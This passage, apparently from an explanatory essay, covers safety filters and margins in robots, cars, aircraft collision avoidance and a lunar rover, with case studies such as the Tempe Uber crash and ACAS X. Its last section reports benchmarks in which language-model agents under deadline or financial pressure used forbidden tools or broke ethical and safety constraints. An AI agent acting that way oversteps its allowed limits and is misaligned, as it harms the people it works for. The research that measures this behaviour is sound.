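The computer starts with V = l and repeats this calculation until V stops changing. Wherever V is negative, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. The filter has to keep the robot out of all these states, not just the hazard itself.

In continuous time, the calculation becomes a differential equation. For hazards at the end of a fixed period it is

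∂V/∂t + max over a of min over b of ∇V·f(x, a, b) = 0

where a is the action, b the disturbance, f the rate at which the state changes, and V equals l at the end of the period. A small change to the equation covers hazards at any time during the period.

For the robot and the wall, V is d − v²/(2a), the distance left to the wall after an emergency stop. If a disturbance can reduce the braking deceleration by up to 0.5 m/s², the speed limit at 80 centimetres from the wall falls from 1.79 to 1.55 m/s.

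The main drawback is the amount of computation. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables, such as distance and speed, but a trillion for six. Engineers can split some systems into smaller parts and solve each one separately.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids this calculation if engineers can write down a suitable measure of safety. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set of states and zero at its edge. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action achieves

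rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. At the edge, h may not fall at all. Further inside it may fall, but more and more slowly as the edge approaches. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the planner wanted:

minimise |u − planner's action|², subject to the inequality above

For the wall, engineers can use h = d − v²/2a. Distance alone wouldn't do, because it ignores speed. If u is the robot's acceleration and α(h) = c·h, the inequality becomes

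u ≤ a·(c·h/v − 1)

At 80 centimetres and one metre per second on dry stone, h is 0.55. With c = 1, the robot has to brake at 0.9 metres per second squared or more. With c = 2, it may still accelerate slightly. When h reaches zero, both settings require full braking, so c determines how early the filter intervenes but not where the limit is.

Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a model error pushes the system out of the safe set, enforcing the same inequality drives it back. This helps when the system has crossed an altitude limit, but it can't undo a robot's collision with a wall.

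A filter of this kind flew on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to calculate h. The software simulates the turn from the present state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·backup, where λ = exp(−β·h)

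The backup has full control at the limit and almost none far from it. In 14 tests, the jet stayed within its altitude limits and virtual fence, even when it flew right beside them for long stretches. In some of these tests, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The jet exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The software enforced the g-force limits by capping the command, which would have been enough if the jet had responded as simply as the model assumed.

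### Enlarging obstacles by a proven amount

Planner-tracker designs build the margin into the planner's map. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) pairs a fast planner that uses a simple model with a controller that uses a detailed one. A longer *FaSTrack* paper (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extends the method. Before the robot sets off, a computer solves a pursuit game with the simple model as the evader, the detailed model as the pursuer, and disturbances hindering the pursuit. The solution gives the largest possible distance between the two, called the tracking error bound, and a controller that keeps the robot within it. The robot then enlarges every obstacle on the planner's map by that bound. Engineers can use almost any planner with this method.

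Suppose the planner treats the robot as a point that moves along a line at up to w metres per second and can reverse instantly. If the robot can accelerate or brake at a, the bound works out as

largest gap = w²/a

At one metre per second on dry stone, the robot follows half a metre behind the point. If the point reverses, the robot overshoots it and is half a metre away on the other side by the time their speeds match. Halving the planner's top speed reduces the gap to 12.5 centimetres.

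Yin, Bujarbaruah and colleagues (2019) use this trade-off to choose the planner's limits in *Optimization Based Planner-Tracker Design for Safety Guarantees*. The region where the planner may go, widened by the error bound, must fit inside the region that is truly safe. Giving the planner more freedom tends to widen the bound, so they look for limits that leave the planner the most room.

This margin comes with a proof, unlike a fixed buffer chosen by trial and error, but the proof relies on the detailed model. If the robot's motors and brakes have only half their assumed power, the robot ends up 1.5 metres beyond the point instead of half a metre.

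### A rule for following distance

When the hazard is another vehicle, the filter also needs assumptions about how that vehicle will behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, writes these assumptions into rules. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

v_r·t + ½·A·t² + (v_r + A·t)²/2b − v_f²/2B

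or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to A before it responds and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rule then requires a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. A rear car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 12.8 metres, so assuming gentle braking leaves about 28 metres to spare. But if a slippery road limits its braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 58.8 metres, and the gap is 18 metres too short. The rule also doesn't cover a front car that hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, which would require a gap of about 65 metres.

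### A lunar rover with an untrusted planner

Some irreversible mistakes don't involve distance. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (November 2026) designed a filter for a rover that maintains an uncrewed lunar base. A foundation model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans the repairs, and the filter is designed not to rely on the model being right. The rover may act on a guess if it can undo the action, for example by looking for a spare part where the inventory lists one. Before an irreversible action, its sensors must confirm every condition the action depends on. The study has two such actions: removing a module from a live power unit, which ruins the connector and needs permission from Earth, and handing over cargo, which locks into place.

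Huang and colleagues prove that if the observations are sound, the rover never takes an irreversible action under false conditions, however bad the plan. It never did in 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, including some with faults injected into every plan that had an irreversible action and others with an inventory in which every entry was false. Since the proof already covers these cases, the trials mainly show that the software follows the rule. A looser rule, which allowed any action not known to be wrong, led to a hazardous action in 7 per cent of the same trials. The injected faults contributed little to this, since the planner usually hadn't scheduled the necessary check in the first place.

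In a more detailed physics simulation, 40 of the rover's 5,537 sensed values (0.72 per cent) were wrong, as were 0.26 per cent of the firm judgements about whether an action had worked. The rover still took no hazardous action in 58 runs, and the filter held back all 23 irreversible actions proposed before the necessary checks. Huang and colleagues also ran trials with random observation errors. Hazardous actions occurred in none of 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2 per cent, in 2 of 1,000 at 5 per cent, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10 per cent. These errors were independent of one another, whereas a deep shadow could make several readings wrong at once.

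The rover's caution added little time. Its median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under a rule that required confirmation before every action.

However, the filter's list of irreversible actions was incomplete. In five of the 58 runs, an item ended up where the rover couldn't pick it up again. The list treated picking up and putting down as reversible, so none of these losses counted as a hazardous action.

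### Filters built on learned world models

Failures such as a spill or a toppling vase are hard to describe with equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore calculates reachability inside a learned world model. A classifier recognises failures, and the filter learns V from futures the model predicts. In one experiment the model described each state with 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution. Such filters normally guard against a fixed set of failures, but *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator specify a new failure with an image while the robot is in use.

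If the world model is wrong, the filter can be wrong too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this by treating states as unsafe when several predictors disagree about them. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested that filter on a simulated car that crossed a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictors still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. A filter that checked whether its value estimates were consistent also failed, because the estimates were consistent with the wrong model.

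Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the sensors then show. It turns recent errors into a radius r, using an adaptive rule like the one for adjusting a margin while driving, and judges an action by

the lowest V(z) among all states z within r of the predicted state

On the slippery patch, the errors rose, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time. In the 480 hardware runs, a robot arm replayed recorded movements for tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, half of which had originally failed. When the camera images arrived late, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

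Like that adaptive rule, the filter reacts only after an error, so it would not help if the slippery patch began at the edge of a drop. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter has no formal safety guarantee. In a simulated robot-arm task, the filter based on disagreement had even fewer failures when conditions changed, but it often stopped the arm from finishing.

### When the planner and the filter share a mistake

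A safety filter gives little protection against a mistake it shares with the planner. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. The maze contained a block that was visible only in the camera images. The planner's world model compressed each image into a short list of numbers that left out the block.

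Mootz and colleagues built one filter on those same numbers, another on a world model retrained with safety labels, and a third on a separate network trained only to predict safety. They set all three to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

| What the filter uses | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's representation | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
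| World model retrained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

As with conformal margins, the 2 per cent target holds only on average, and the first two filters missed far more than that share of the block hazards. Mootz and colleagues also compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, where the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that shared the planner's representation distinguished none of the pairs, while the one with its own network got 86 per cent right.

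With the separate network, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of runs with wall contact fell from 37 to 6 per cent, although the two more restrictive filters reduced it to 1 per cent or less. These results come from one maze and one world model. The separate network used the same camera as the planner's model, so it could recover information the model had discarded, but not anything the camera did not capture.

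A separate model doesn't help if its designers overlooked the same danger, such as wet stone or the cyclist who has to swerve around the robot.

### Driving at the filter's limit

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and left extending the calibration to a planner's proposals for future work. A larger search can find the filter's mistakes just as it finds overrated plans. Suppose a planner makes a new proposal after each refusal, and each dangerous proposal has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting through. With 35 dangerous proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 51 per cent.

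Even without such selection, a planner that minimises time gains by using everything the filter permits. The robot therefore approaches the wall at exactly the filter's limit, √(2·a·d), and at that speed any overestimate of the brakes causes a collision. A filter that assumes perfect steering would also let the robot drive along the quay one centimetre from the water, because continuing straight is safe under that assumption. It would require more clearance only if its model included something that could push the robot sideways.

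Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the filter more pessimistic assumptions than the planner. A filter always set for braking on wet stone halves the robot's permitted speed near a wall, even on dry days, but hardly changes the permitted speed in open space. When it rains, the filter has the right limit even if the planner is still set for dry stone.

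## Does the pattern appear in vehicles and software agents in use?

Many cars have a safety filter. The Volvo XC90, for example, warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. In March 2018, Uber was testing its automated driving system in an XC90 in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo's filter switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. One evening the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

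Records of real accidents often lack the detail to show whether the designers gave up safety margin to save time or gain some other benefit, or whether a model was wrong. In the Tempe accident, however, the car logged what its software detected, predicted and planned, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the main entries.

### The Tempe crash

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (71 km/h) when it first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and what it predicted.

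| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
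| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could no longer detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification held for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

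At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the planner generated a path around her on the right. That path might have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking from left to right. Three tenths of a second later, the software predicted a collision, and the planned path was no longer possible.

The car still did not brake hard, because Uber had built in a delay. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 63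 km/h when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

The logged speeds give a rough idea of how much each fault contributed. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 47 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand, so a correct prediction then would have been just early enough, even with those limits.

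About 22 metres remained 1.2 seconds before impact. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 29 km/h, but with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 56 km/h. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have helped little, and the wrong predictions did more harm than the delay.

Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car slowed down enough to give her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

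Uber gave up safety margin in Tempe to avoid false alarms, not to save time. Streetsblog SF's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) reports a claim by two anonymous Uber sources that the company had also made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. The log also shows that the system's model was wrong, but not that the planner passed close to a known hazard because the route was shorter.

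The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked recordings of the remaining one. After the crash, the company restored the second operator and left Volvo's filter switched on. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable.

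### How an aircraft system decides when to warn

Aviation engineers also have to balance false alarms against late warnings, and they have published much more about how they do it. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line and that the pilot will respond after five seconds. It works out whether climbing or descending would give more vertical separation, then issues the weakest instruction in that direction that achieves a required minimum. In one example, the minimum is 400 feet (about 120 metres), and TCAS tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, although 2,500 would leave more room. It therefore tends to plan for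 little more separation than the minimum.

These assumptions contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they did. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew. Its logic did not allow the reversal. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but TCAS still relied on fixed assumptions about how pilots respond.

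Its intended successor, ACAS X, is derived from an MDP. In the version that tells pilots to climb or descend, five variables describe the state: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The world model gives the other aircraft random accelerations and allows for a range of delays before the pilot responds. A near collision has a large cost, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction has a smaller one.

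A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and stores the expected cost of every instruction in a table. In 2012, doing this for a problem with up to 10 million states took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X reads the table once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the stored costs over the states the aircraft might be in, then picks the instruction with the lowest average.

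The costs assigned to near collisions and instructions determine when the system issues an instruction. For example, suppose a near collision costs 10,000 and an instruction costs 10. If the system had only one chance to act, it would issue the instruction whenever this reduced the chance of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. Doubling the cost of an instruction to 20 would raise that threshold to 0.2 points, so the system would allow more risk before issuing one.

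ACAS X can also wait and decide again a second later. If two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it may not yet be clear which will end up higher. An early instruction could send the pilot the wrong way and then need reversing, so waiting can have a lower expected cost.

Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a simplified version of ACAS X that gives no instruction in the last five seconds before a collision. In its model, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so an instruction that late adds a penalty and has no benefit. Raising the penalty for collisions would not change this. If some pilots react faster, the system would miss a chance to save them. The full ACAS X model therefore allows for faster and slower responses.

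### Tuning the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers adjusted the costs over 15 months and nine versions. They wanted to prevent near collisions, defined as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, without giving pilots unnecessary instructions. More than 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts came during normal operations.

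The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more instructions to climb or descend. The engineers raised the penalty for alerts and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the speed the instruction required. Later versions more often told pilots to level off, which many intended to do anyway, or to limit their rate of climb or descent.

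The final version issued half as many alerts as TCAS and 28 per cent fewer disruptive ones. (The paper's abstract gives a larger reduction in alerts, 59 per cent.) Holland and colleagues also simulated millions of encounters to compare the risk of a near collision with the risk when aircraft had neither system:

| Near collisions, as a share of those with no system | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
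| Caused by the system's own instructions | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Not prevented by the system | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total reported | 3.60% | 1.48% |

ACAS X both improved safety and reduced alerts compared with TCAS. This was possible because TCAS did not achieve the best available balance between the two. With a better model of how aircraft and pilots behave, ACAS X could omit many unnecessary alerts and still prevent more near collisions. Once a system uses its model well, reducing alerts is more likely to reduce safety. A version of ACAS X tuned for safety alone might have prevented even more near collisions.

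However, unnecessary alerts can reduce safety. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS alerts so frequently on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its climb and descend instructions there. A planner with no penalty for alerts would not account for this risk. The alert penalty in ACAS X is therefore partly a safety measure, whereas saving a minute on the quay only saves time.

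The 2012 version of ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS on those parallel approaches, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the extra alerts to the model, which did not include parallel approaches. In this case, the error made the system too cautious. Engineers later developed a separate table for such approaches.

### A test with European traffic

EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, tested a later version of ACAS X for its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). The tests used simulated encounters based on European radar data and equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS X issued about 60 per cent fewer instructions than TCAS. It was also 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS when pilots followed their instructions, and about 47 per cent safer when one pilot did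 not.

The gain is larger when a pilot ignores an instruction. One would expect this from a planner that, like Sarsa in the cliff-walking task, allows for departures from the ideal plan.

But between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS prevented more near collisions than ACAS X when both aircraft had collision-avoidance systems and their pilots followed the instructions. ACAS X also issued an instruction in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that the encounters without instructions all involved aircraft approaching each other very slowly, and that the missing instructions did not reduce safety in its simulations.

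The overall safety gain for pilots who follow instructions was much smaller than the 59 per cent that Holland and colleagues reported. The two studies used different traffic, software versions and mixtures of equipment, so the gap does not measure overfitting. It does show that a safety gain measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another.

These results come from simulations because collisions between airliners are rare. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transport at about one every 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year. That is about one collision every nine years, so comparing two systems by counting crashes would take decades. Near collisions are more common, since fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision, and counting them gives direct information about clearance.

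Engineers also tested ACAS X in flight. Two sets of development flights included 279 scripted encounters, and a nine-month trial in normal operations led to changes in the system's traffic warnings and tracking software. Regulators have since accepted ACAS X as an international standard, but current rules still require TCAS.

### Speeding Teslas in Belgium

Car companies publish less about how their planners weigh time against risk, so outsiders mostly have to judge the planners by how the cars drive. In 2026 the Belgian road-safety organisation Johanna.be tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that drives the car while a person watches and stays ready to take over. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports the results.

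In 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones tested, the car averaged 44 km/h. It displayed the wrong speed limit in 90 per cent of the zones. In some, it continued at 50 km/h moments after correctly identifying a 30 km/h sign. It did not display the correct limit on any of the six streets where cyclists have priority, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists there, which Belgian law prohibits. The driver had to stop it several times.

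The extra speed reduces the safety margin. Suppose a car starts braking half a second after a child steps out, then slows at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops in about 9 metres, including the distance covered before braking. From 44 km/h, it is still travelling at about 37 km/h after 9 metres and needs nearly 17 metres in total to stop.

The wrong limits on the display suggest that the system had the wrong constraint, either because it did not retain the limit it had read or because something else overrode the sign. The speeding therefore does not show that the planner was trading safety for time. A planner that always kept to the limit it was given would also speed if that limit was too high, and a higher penalty for speeding would not stop it.

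The overtaking could likewise come from a failure to recognise the type of street. Johanna.be found that FSD otherwise drove fairly courteously near pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. The attempts to overtake were illegal, but the reported figures do not include how close the car came to the cyclists.

A complaint about Tesla's robotaxis is weaker evidence of a similar problem. On 9 October, the US road-safety regulator opened a file to decide whether to grant a petition alleging that the cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The file lists four incident reports, no crashes and no injuries among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Limits in such zones often apply only at certain times, so a car needs information about both where the zone is and whether the limit is active.

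In an earlier investigation of FSD, NHTSA received several reports of traffic violations at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. It concluded that the problem might be repeatable, and Tesla then acted to address it. Random errors would be spread across many junctions, so a cluster at one suggests that the system consistently got something wrong about that junction.

### Crash rates that point the other way

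Tesla's own figures suggest that FSD leaves more margin than human drivers do. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting its applications for European approval, reports 74 to 84 per cent fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than when people drove Teslas themselves. A count of these activations is closer to a measure of safety margin than a crash count is, because emergency braking activates when a car is about to hit something.

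Still, a supervising driver who takes over early prevents both the crash and the emergency braking, and their absence counts in FSD's favor. The braking system may also miss the same hazards as FSD if both rely on the same cameras, much like the maze filter that shared its planner's representation. The trips on which people use FSD are also not a random sample.

The same difficulties affect crash comparisons. Thai (2026) reports Tesla's claim that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five European countries. Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons with US averages involve assumptions about differences in reporting, including the many crashes never reported to police. It considers comparing its own cars with and without FSD more direct. This avoids some reporting problems but still measures the system and its human supervisor together.

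Waymo's robotaxis provide stronger evidence because they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) of this driving with estimated human crash rates in the same areas. They reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

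Those large reductions make it hard to argue that automated planners inevitably drive too close to danger. But a crash rate covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Hao's robot-arm policies with thin clearances also succeeded about as often as those with wide clearances until the pillars were enlarged. To find out whether a robotaxi has a similar weakness, researchers would need data on its distances to other road users, its braking reserve and its performance when the road or the sensors change.

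### Language-model agents under pressure

Agents built on language models use software tools to carry out tasks, often with a deadline, budget or target. Two benchmarks from late 2025 tested whether these pressures make them break rules.

*PropensityBench*, by Sehwag and colleagues, gave agents nearly 6,000 tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The agents had simulated tools, including dangerous ones that their instructions forbade them to use. The test then added pressure, such as a tight deadline, a financial loss or a shortage of resources. Across a dozen models, agents chose a forbidden tool in an average of about 19 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 47 per cent with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

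ODCV-Bench, by Li, Fung and colleagues, used 40 tasks that each had a performance target and an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each task had one version that instructed the agent to achieve the result and another that only gave it an incentive, which separates following a bad order from choosing to break a constraint. Violation rates for the 12 models ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, with nine between 30 and 50 per cent. Newer models have since replaced the models used in both tests, so the figures may not describe the agents that companies use now.

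These experiments provide clearer evidence than the driving cases that pressure to achieve a goal can make an agent give up something else. In *PropensityBench*, agents used forbidden tools more often when the researchers added pressure. A wrong world model seems less important here. The agents' instructions named the forbidden tools, and in ODCV-Bench, when models were asked separately about an action they had taken during the task, they often judged it unethical. Neither benchmark shows whether the agents compared plans by an explicit cost, as a route planner does.

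How often an agent breaks rules does not measure its safety margin. Suppose an agent schedules lorry deliveries, and drivers must rest for at least 11 hours between shifts. A schedule with exactly 11 hours of rest follows the rule, but any delay will either shorten the driver's rest or make the next delivery late. A schedule with 10 hours and 59 minutes of rest breaks the rule but is almost equally safe. An agent could never break a rule and still leave no slack in any of its schedules, or it could often break a harmless rule and never come near an accident.

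The comparison with safety margins is valid when researchers increase the pressure in steps and record where the agent first breaks the rule. Suppose two scheduling agents obey the rest rule under the normal delivery deadline. If one breaks the rule when the deadline is 5 per cent shorter and the other only at 50 per cent, the second has a larger margin against deadline pressure. Hao's test with thicker pillars is of the same kind.

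However, it measures only how much pressure the agent tolerates. To measure the margin in the schedules, researchers would also have to record how many hours of rest each schedule leaves above the limit and check what happens when the lorries run late.
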